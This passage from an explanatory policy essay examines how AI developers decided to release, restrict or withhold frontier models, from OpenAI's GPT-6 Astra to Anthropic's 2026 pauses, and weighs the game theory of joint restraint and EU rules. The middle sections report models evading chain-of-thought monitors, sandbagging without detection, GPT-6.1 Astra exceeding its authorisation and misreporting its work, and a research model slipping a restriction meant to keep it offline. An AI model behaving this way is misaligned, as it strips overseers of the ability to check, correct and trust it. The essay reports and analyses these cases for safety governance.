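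OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra targets and some standard tools, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked it to try again on the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

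Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 (38 percent) of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34 (15 percent). Some of the successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

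This evidence falls somewhat short of a literal reading of the first part of the definition. OpenAI had shown success against one browser and one operating system, which is not obviously "many" critical systems, and the outside laboratory had not reproduced success against the best-defended kind. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results to justify rating Astra only High. Instead, it chose the higher rating, which committed it to stronger safeguards, and this counts in its favour.

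The same launch shows that the way a developer counts refusals can decide a model's rating. Astra scored 63 percent on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80 percent that OpenAI uses as a sign of High capability in biology. But Astra had declined many questions, and OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90 percent. Astra exceeded the cutoffs on three of the four tests for High, either outright or after this adjustment, so OpenAI kept it at High in biology.

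OpenAI used four tests for Critical capability in biology, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI wrote that setting thresholds for them was difficult. It chose preliminary figures after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. On one task, predicting how small changes affect a protein, Astra scored 0.40, well below the threshold of 0.60. However, OpenAI chose that threshold for Astra, the first model it was applied to, and nobody yet knows how closely success at such predictions corresponds to the ability to design a pathogen.

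### When OpenAI specified its Critical safeguards

OpenAI's halt clause applies only until the company has specified Critical-level safeguards. The 2025 framework described safeguards for High models and left the Critical standard for later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

Three of OpenAI's publications could count as the missing specification. On 7 August it listed stricter controls for Astra, including isolated test environments, limited network access, encrypted weights and monitoring of all the model's tool use. OpenAI said it was still implementing some of them, and it did not describe them as a standard for Critical models. On 18 August it gave more detail about its research systems. It required stronger isolation for any program that ran model-written code, and it arranged its networks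 so that a single break-in would not open a path to the internet. It applied the strictest version to Astra because the model "may" be Critical.

OpenAI gave the clearest answer on 1 September, when it stated two requirements in *Path to Astra* under the heading "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". The safeguards had to robustly prevent malicious users from developing attacks on well-defended critical systems. They also had to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took on its own, and this second requirement applied to development as well as release.

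In the same post, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged that its safeguards were good enough. If the halt clause applies only once OpenAI has formally rated a model Critical, the company never had to stop development, because it published the rating and the specification together. If the clause applied from 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule the rating out, development should have stopped for 25 days. OpenAI paused a lot of work then, but it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls and restarted its largest run four days before it published the specification.

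OpenAI may have had a complete internal standard earlier than this. It wrote an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details it withheld because they could help attackers, and by 28 August it had raised the safety and security requirements for its training environments. The clause is meant to ensure that the standard comes before the work it governs, but the public can't tell whether it did.

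The published requirements also lack a pass mark. "Robustly prevent" could mean that one attack in a hundred succeeds, or one in a million. If a company writes a specification this general after it has built the safeguards, the safeguards are likely to meet it.

### How strong the safeguards were

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also used classifiers to monitor for cyber misuse, treated risky-looking accounts more strictly, and kept a team on call at all hours to deal with new jailbreaks. *Path to Astra* does not give the figure that matters most for the first requirement, which is how often an attack would get past the model's refusals and all the other safeguards combined.

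The restriction on access probably did more. OpenAI released Astra to the public for defensive work such as reviewing code for security, but blocked functions such as creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. It gave the fuller version to a small group of testers that included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name them. It planned to widen access through its Daybreak Blue programme once it was confident in the safeguards.

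This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because everyone uses the same underlying model. The public version is safe only as long as the refusals and classifiers work, while the safety of the testers' version also depends on whether OpenAI has chosen its testers well. OpenAI expected the extra checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including security work by defenders.

The evidence on the second requirement, containing the model's own harmful actions, was more troubling, although OpenAI's results looked good at first. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and added shortcuts that a model could take only by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to take them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as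 many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI's monitors partly depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to attack a decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less reasoning, and wrote none in some successful attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of these attacks. OpenAI's production system checks both reasoning and actions, so this weakness is serious but not decisive.

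When testers told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this covertly, it would "likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI found no evidence that Astra had sandbagged without being told to. But the finding that Astra is below Critical in biology depends on tests that the model could have failed on purpose without anyone noticing.

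The UK's AI Security Institute tested related abilities before the launch. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve ones that take a person under 4 minutes. The institute concluded that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but made no claim about whether it does so in practice. The institute had limited time and did not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent.

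Later in September, the institute reported that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a software supply chain in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model, but both can be right because the tests differed and a model may respect an explicit warning yet misbehave without one. The public learned of the less favourable result weeks after OpenAI had decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

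OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended the release, and the company's leadership approved it. Outside testers supplied evidence about Astra, but none of them had to agree that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it had dropped that plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

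In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued tasks without asking for permission and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Jain described a trade-off. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but a more persistent model may also overstep its limits.

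No written capability threshold explains why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI sold its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the highest threshold in the company's framework, and did not announce that GPT-6.1 Astra had crossed any new one. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it tended to behave, and OpenAI's thresholds mostly measure capabilities.

Four weeks earlier, though, OpenAI had included "a very high standard for alignment" among its safeguards for models with Critical cyber capability. If GPT-6.1 Astra kept its predecessor's hacking skills, a habit of exceeding its authority would count against it under that standard, and OpenAI could have said that its framework blocked the release. In the remarks quoted by the press, Jain mentioned a bar but didn't connect it to the framework. The public evidence suggests that people at the company judged the model unready after seeing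 poor test results. That may have been the right decision, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the framework, and they can't tell how far the model fell short.

The decision also required OpenAI to give up less than withholding GPT-6 Astra would have. The company already had a strong model on the market, so it was giving up only an improvement. It was under public pressure as well. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

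In the week before 20 September, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models for a separate reason. On 20 September a different research model got around a restriction meant to keep it offline during training. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but according to Mint the run continued for about another two and a half hours. If this was a top-priority alert, OpenAI missed its 30-minute limit for pausing such work by about two hours, in the first known test of that rule. The wider pause that followed was a response to an incident, and OpenAI did not present it as the result of a model crossing a threshold.

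### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

The latest known case involves Anthropic, which had dropped its fixed rule nine months earlier. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

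Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by six weeks. Johnson applies the six weeks to the release pause, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* separates the two and says early training of the next model moved from November to January. The Scripps account fits Amodei's quoted words better, since he said the release pause would last until the classifiers improved and gave no date. Anthropic may extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

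Amodei said the training delay was proactive and did not follow a safety incident. Anthropic planned to use the time to better protect model weights and improve alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic kept the models unreleased because their safeguard classifiers fell short of the standard the company "believed" was right. The pause closely resembles a do-not-deploy condition in operation. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and in this case Anthropic was willing, though its current policy did not require it to wait. The company could end the pause by the same kind of judgement,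 and outsiders would have no published test result to compare with the decision.

### The tally

The table lists the first model that a company treated as reaching each level, and the known cases in which a company held a model back. For later models at the same level, such as GPT-5.6 Sol at High in cyberattack, companies mostly repeated an earlier decision. The table leaves out the US government's 2026 order that made Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 (described by thezvi in *AI #173*), because the decision was not Anthropic's.

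| Model | Reason the company gave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out its weapons threshold | Released with safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early warning for cyberattack | Released while work on safeguards sped up |
| ChatGPT agent | High in biology, as a precaution | Released with safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyberattack, as a precaution | Released with safeguards |
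| GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyberattack | Delayed by weeks, then released with safeguards and restricted cyber functions |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Company judgement about cyber risk | Restricted to selected organisations |
| Meta's Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Delayed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeded its scope and misreported its work | Withheld, with no new date |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | Misuse classifiers not good enough | Delayed |

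By main outcome, five models were released with safeguards in place or to follow, one was restricted, and three were delayed. No developer permanently refused to release its model. GPT-6.1 Astra came closest to a permanent refusal. Reporters variously described it as delayed, shelved and scrapped, but OpenAI did not say it would never release the model or a repaired version.

The companies released all five models whose treatment they tied to a written threshold. They restricted or held back models in the other four cases, but the reasons they gave did not depend on crossing a threshold. This pattern is consistent with thresholds working as intended, because a threshold is supposed to make a company build safeguards, and a company that has built them in time has no reason to withhold the model. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent both launched with working safeguards, which might have been weaker if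 the companies had no threshold to prepare for.

Astra is the only model in the table that a written threshold visibly slowed, and the Hugging Face incident also contributed to that delay. The held-back models failed in other ways: Anthropic's classifiers were too weak, and GPT-6.1 Astra did things it had no permission to do. Companies that want their frameworks to cover such cases will need written standards for safeguards and behaviour as definite as those for capability.

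### Decisions that outsiders cannot see

These nine cases are not a representative sample and probably undercount holds, because a company can keep a cancelled model secret but not a release. Nobody knows what share of holds become public. If it were one in three, the four known restricted or withheld models would mean there were twelve in total, compared with five releases.

How the known holds became public supports this worry. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper report that OpenAI then confirmed. Zuckerberg mentioned the Muse delay in an argument about slowing down the industry. Amodei disclosed Anthropic's pause some time after it began, in an essay calling for new laws, and did not name the models. Those two delays might have stayed private if neither man had wanted to make a point.

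Companies can also have reasons to exaggerate the role of safety in a delay. A model may be late because it is too expensive to run or because a rival's is better, and citing safety is more flattering. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when trading opened after its announcement, according to Nolan. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that announcing a delay need not hurt a company. Outsiders would need the test results and the original launch plan to tell whether safety caused a delay, and companies rarely publish their launch plans.

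The table would not include the most important cases, those in which a company wrongly found that a model was below a threshold. The company would release such a model normally, with ordinary safeguards and a reassuring system card. This could happen if a model underperformed on purpose during testing, which OpenAI admits it might not catch with Astra, or if the testing was hurried or the cutoff badly chosen. To find such errors, outsiders have to test the models that companies have declared safe, with enough time and access to dispute the companies' findings.

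## Whether a company can hold back when rivals do not

Anthropic's delays in November 2026 were voluntary, because in February the company had dropped its rule requiring them. Firstpost reported that under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause the scaling" of its models or delay their deployment when its safeguards did not keep up with their capabilities. The main reason it gave was competition, which any other signatory of the Seoul commitments could also cite.

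### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. According to GovAI, it thought that if it paused alone it might fall behind, which would be bad for safety. It therefore turned some measures into recommendations for the whole industry. One was Security Level 4, the second-highest on a scale from the research organisation RAND, at which a developer can protect its model weights from most attacks by leading state-backed hackers. GovAI stressed that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. But a do-not-deploy condition is a promise to wait for safeguards the developer does not yet have, and Anthropic gave up that promise.

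Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its policy as the product of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and promised more transparency and accountability in its decisions. It was blunter in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, in which it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic had long allowed some exception for what others might do, and had broadened it over time. In 2023 it said it might substantially loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. By version 2.2, a footnote covered any frontier developer that had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because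 its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 made competitors' behaviour central to the policy.

The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* uses this history to defend the change, pointing out that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and holds the company responsible for that. A commenter replied that this was much more than an impression, saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it.

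Both are right about different things. Version 3.0 was predictable from the footnote in version 2.2, but not from what staff told people who asked. The staff's failure to convey this is the more damaging problem, because few people read footnotes, and recruits, customers and officials rely on what a company tells them its policy means.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. He asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" That question is probably the strongest objection, because Anthropic wrote the first of these frameworks.

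Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview within two months of dropping the rule, but restricted it to selected organisations even though its policy did not require this. The restriction weakens the suspicion that Anthropic dropped the rule so that it could release a dangerous product. Anthropic seems to have wanted the freedom to decide for itself more than it wanted to release that particular model.

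Later versions have not restored the rule, and Anthropic describes its voluntary November measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### OpenAI's and Google's clauses about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if a rival has gone ahead without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has produced or released a system with High or Critical capability in that area, and must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

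Suppose a rival sells a model that can help novices make a known pathogen, and its safeguards stop 60 percent of attacks. OpenAI's model has the same ability, but its safeguards stop 95 percent. OpenAI could argue that weakening its safeguards to stop only 75 percent would add little danger, because anyone they blocked could already use the rival's model. That argument would no longer hold if the rival withdrew its model or strengthened its safeguards, but OpenAI's clause does not specify when the old standard returns.

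Google's exception is broader. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google warned that some safeguards are much less effective unless developers adopt them widely. It described these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google also considers whether its security matches the security other developers apply to similar models. This is partly reasonable, because a thief who finds Google's servers too hard to break into can try to steal a similar model from a competitor. But the comparison shows only whether Google's security is worse than its peers', so every developer could pass even if a foreign intelligence service could break into all of their systems.

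All of these exceptions are hard to reconcile with paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, which makes no allowance for competitors. A company could try to avoid the conflict by defining its threshold in terms of marginal risk, which the commitments allow if the company explains its choice. A rival's reckless release would then make the company's own model look safer without any change to the rules.

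OpenAI's biology threshold, by contrast, has a fixed baseline, so a rival's release does not affect whether a model has crossed it. The clause instead changes what OpenAI must do once a model has crossed the threshold. This approach is harder to reconcile with paragraph IV, which requires safeguards to achieve the same result regardless of what anyone else has released.

OpenAI does better on the duty to publish changes and reasons, because it described the exception in advance and promised to announce any use of it. Anthropic also explained its change, though the Seoul preamble does not mention competition as a reason. Google's comparison with its peers is the hardest for outsiders to track. Staff could make it during an internal review, and the test itself does not require Google to disclose that its competitors' practices had lowered the standard.

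### An example with two companies

In a hypothetical case, two companies have each trained a model that crosses the same threshold, and neither has adequate safeguards yet. Each can hold its model back or release it. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of the companies, in invented units that combine profit, reputation and its concern about causing harm.

| The company | Its rival | No checks | Fast verification | Penalty of 3 for releasing |
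|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Releases | Holds back | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Holds back | Releases | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Releases | Releases | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Without any checks, a company should hold back if its rival does, because 8 is better than 7, and release if its rival releases, because 3 is better than 1. Both companies would prefer 8 each, but they can easily end up with 3 each if they don't trust one another.

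The amount of trust they need is easy to work out. If *p* is the probability that the rival will hold back, then:

> Value of holding back = 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 7*p*
>
> Value of releasing = 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 4*p*

Holding back is better only if *p*, the chance that the rival also holds back, is more than 2/3. A company that thinks this chance is 60 percent will release its model, even though it would prefer that neither company did. Holding back is harder to justify when there are more rivals. If a company has five rivals, each with an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, which is below 2/3. A single defector could therefore be enough to make everyone release, even if each company is fairly trustworthy.

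Now suppose that evaluators work inside both companies and would quickly report a release, so the other company could follow within weeks. Releasing alone is then worth only 4, because the head start is short, and holding back while the rival releases is worth 2.5 instead of 1. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 2.5 + 5.5*p* and releasing is worth 3 + *p*, so a company should hold back if *p* is more than about 11 percent. Verification makes holding back much less risky, but two companies that were each certain the other would release would still both release.

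A penalty can solve that problem as well. If the penalty for releasing is 3 units, a company should hold back whatever its rival does. It gets 8 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival releases. Any penalty above 2 would be enough in this example if it were certain to be imposed. If regulators caught only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be more than 4, which is more than a company earns when both release.

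The result depends on releasing alone being worth 7. If it were worth 10, each company would do better to release even if it knew its rival was holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had held back. Trust would not help in that case, and verification would help only if it also shortened the head start. A penalty above 2 would still work if it were certain to be imposed.

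Anthropic and OpenAI both talk as if they were in the first situation and would accept limits that applied to everyone. OpenAI complains that it must increasingly make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". But a company in the prisoner's dilemma would also call for joint restraint, since it would benefit if its rivals held back. The companies' actions are better evidence. Anthropic put off training its next model without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, at what it calls a real competitive cost.

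A company can therefore hold back alone, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI's pause is the weaker example, because it followed a series of security incidents and the company might have had to stop anyway. Neither case shows what a company would do if its safeguards needed another year of work.

### How much a lone refusal achieves

The argument against withholding a model when rivals do not is that an attacker needs only one capable model. If a competitor already offers similar help with a weapon, withholding a second model may prevent very little additional harm. The company that withholds it also loses customers, and probably researchers who want to work on the best systems.

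A company that stopped training models could also lose some of its ability to make AI safer, because it would have less to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that when people first called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now considers current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers don't.

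Amodei also believes that a leading company can get others to improve their safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

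This mechanism weakens the case for dropping a commitment. If competitors copy Anthropic's good practices, they can copy its retreats too, so a refusal to deploy would have influenced them as well as keeping one model off the market. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes a more basic objection that Anthropic leads others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He considers that a bad bargain because he thinks even Anthropic's standard of safety is woefully inadequate.

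The claim that one company's refusal changes little is fairly convincing for misuse, because attackers can switch to another model. It is much less convincing for a model that escapes its developer's control, because a rival's reckless model doesn't make the company's own model any safer. Suppose each of two models has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this way. If only one company runs its model, the risk is 2 percent. If both do, it is 1 − 0.98², or just under 4 percent. The second company nearly doubles the risk, so it can't justify running its model on the grounds that the first company already does.

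Another objection to rules that depend on rivals is that they let every company's standards fall together. For example, three companies might have safeguards that stop 95, 94 and 80 percent of attacks. The first may lower its safeguards as long as they stay better than the worst competitor's, so it drops to 85. The second has the same rule and now faces two weaker rivals, so it drops to 82. Both have followed their rules, but the least careful company has in effect set the standard for all three. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer prevents it from becoming the worst, but still lets it fall most of the way to that level. Its other requirement, that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk, limits the decline better if the company applies it honestly.

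Conditional promises still have an advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that will hold back no matter what gives its rival an incentive to release, because the rival can count on having the market to itself. A company can remove that incentive by promising to hold back only as long as its rival does. This works best if the company's response depends on something both sides can check, and if the company returns to the strict rule once the rival improves. The existing clauses mostly lack these features. They permit a company to relax the rule when others do badly and include little or nothing about tightening it again.

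### Earlier plans for a joint pause

The companies knew about this problem before the first frameworks. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that leading developers might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, backed by a new international organisation. It did not propose a figure.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed plan in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models while researchers investigate. All the developers resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

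The paper describes four ways to organise this, which match the example above fairly well. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure, which changes the payoffs a little if customers or staff care. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions, which gives each more reason to expect the others to pause. In the third, a single auditor tests everyone's models, so nobody has to take a competitor's word for the result. In the fourth, the law requires developers to pause and can penalise those that don't.

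Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to the middle two. Competition authorities exist partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products, and a joint pause looks much like that. If an American court treated it as a restriction of output, the agreement would be illegal in itself, as Lawfare explains, so the companies could not defend it by showing that it made the public safer. A firmer commitment gives rivals more reason to trust it but is also easier to attack in court.

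In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. He suggested limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. Such an exemption would have to be narrow, because companies allowed to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release might also agree, for commercial reasons, that a cheaper competitor's model is too dangerous.

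### The proposals of autumn 2026

Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, whom he described as the key to checking whether companies were keeping any commitment to slow down. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic adopted only the first step because the other two depended on other parties.

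He preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. When a model reached a defined level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it. This is close to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, except that the companies would share the same thresholds. According to NDTV Profit, he also considered limits on computing power and on using AI to improve AI, but thought companies could get around these more easily than tests of a model's behaviour.

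OpenAI took a similar position that month, calling for international standards that would set agreed baselines for safeguards and help solve "collective action problems", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree not to pass a common capability limit until they can monitor their models better. As an example of better monitoring, he suggested developing an alternative to the systems that look for warning signs in a model's written reasoning, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He might want an alternative because OpenAI has had trouble monitoring Astra.

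On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI published their next proposals within hours of each other. Amodei proposed principles for legislation, while OpenAI proposed common standards for developers.

| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | A qualified government agency | Developers, through shared standards; the role of governments is open |
| What they measure | Capability, with no values given | Perplexity, alongside other evaluations |
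| What a developer must show to go on | Safety improvements that match the new capability | Sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor the model |
| How far AI may help build its successor, or surpass people | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may work on the next one, except on safety | Limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which can change over time |
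| What happens to a developer that refuses | Regulators could block training, release or internal use | Not specified |

Diario TI reports that Amodei wants compliance to be mandatory, as in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. InfoCom points out that OpenAI's text does not say how anyone would enforce its limits. Without enforcement, OpenAI's standards would give companies a common definition of restraint but little protection against a rival that ignored it. OpenAI also admits that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", so rivals could disagree about whether a company had broken them.

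A shared limit based on perplexity would also need very precise measurement. OpenAI published figures for cross-entropy loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Exame reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, an improvement of 0.08. If another company's test text were slightly easier to predict and lowered its model's loss by 0.04, the model would seem half a generation more advanced than it was. Companies would need to test all their models on the same secret text before they could agree on a limit. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and has not proposed that range as the limit.

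Google DeepMind's position is less definite. Its 2025 framework supports the principle that developers should adopt the most demanding safeguards together, but also gives competition as a reason it might not adopt a safeguard. Google signed the White House accord in September. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, however, Amodei's plan had more detail and more explicit limits than anything from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft or xAI. By that assessment, Google has no comparably specific plan for removing competition as a reason not to adopt safeguards.

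The Information reported in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* that Altman had taken employees through three proposals under discussion in the industry. It predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to slow AI development at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

### China and the demand for a full stop

An agreement among American companies does not bind developers elsewhere. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. On his view, democratic countries can safely slow down only while they keep their lead, so he proposes combining pacing with tighter export controls on advanced chips and better protection against the theft of model weights.

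His framework for international agreements has four tiers. The lowest bans especially dangerous uses of AI, such as developing biological weapons, and the next requires safety assessments before release. The upper tiers limit AI's ability to improve itself and, eventually, the general pace of development. NDTV Profit notes that the lower tiers look more achievable. They are also closer to a do-not-deploy condition. A country that accepts them loses less if others cheat, whereas secret work at the upper tiers could shift the balance of power.

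Some politicians want to go much further. Common Dreams reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to Amodei's second essay by promoting a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would remove the need to decide at each threshold whether the safeguards were good enough, but it would still require a definition of "too powerful" and someone able to test for it.

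Zvi also thinks the United States has a larger lead over China than Amodei assumes, and asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant developer. The answer matters because Amodei gives several reasons for continuing to develop AI. If he mainly fears rivals, verification and penalties could change what Anthropic does. But he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, and an agreement with rivals would leave both reasons in place.

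## How laws and governments have taken up the condition

A company that expects its rivals to release dangerous models may decide that it has to release its own. Governments can discourage this by penalizing the release, and they have done so in different ways. The European Union's code of practice forbids a developer to proceed while the risk is unacceptable. California lets each large developer write its own framework but requires the developer to follow it. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit. These laws differ most in what happens when a company releases a model that it should have withheld under its own framework. Depending on the law, the government might be able to order the model withdrawn, or only to sue for a modest fine.

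### The European rule against proceeding

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to these models. The act does not specify how, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, that developers can follow to show they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool that gives signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers who prove compliance in some other way.

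The code's chapter on safety and security, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains the closest thing in any of these laws to a do-not-deploy condition. Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to divide each main risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond the model's present abilities. The signatory must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough. It must also leave a safety margin for tests that understate the model's abilities, improvements after the test, and safeguards that users get around.

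Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop a model further, release it in Europe or use it only after determining that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, the signatory must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it "as necessary". It must then add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment before going ahead.

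This is stricter than paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments because it also covers internal use and withdrawal, and it has no qualifier like "in the extreme". But the company still decides whether the risk is acceptable, so a developer with weak safeguards could set a lenient standard and find that its model meets it.

The code makes it harder for a company to change or depart from its framework unnoticed. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it, and do the same for every update, with a log of what changed and why. Before putting a model on the market, the company must also prepare a report that justifies accepting the risks and explains how it decided to proceed. At least once a year, it must review its compliance with the framework and record any failure to follow it. An official could therefore compare the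 company's decision with its own rule, which outsiders can rarely do.

Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories have accepted the safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. METR counted IBM and Mistral AI among the eight signatories with no published framework. They would have to give the AI Office a framework if any of their models counted as posing systemic risk. The drafters expected this requirement to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

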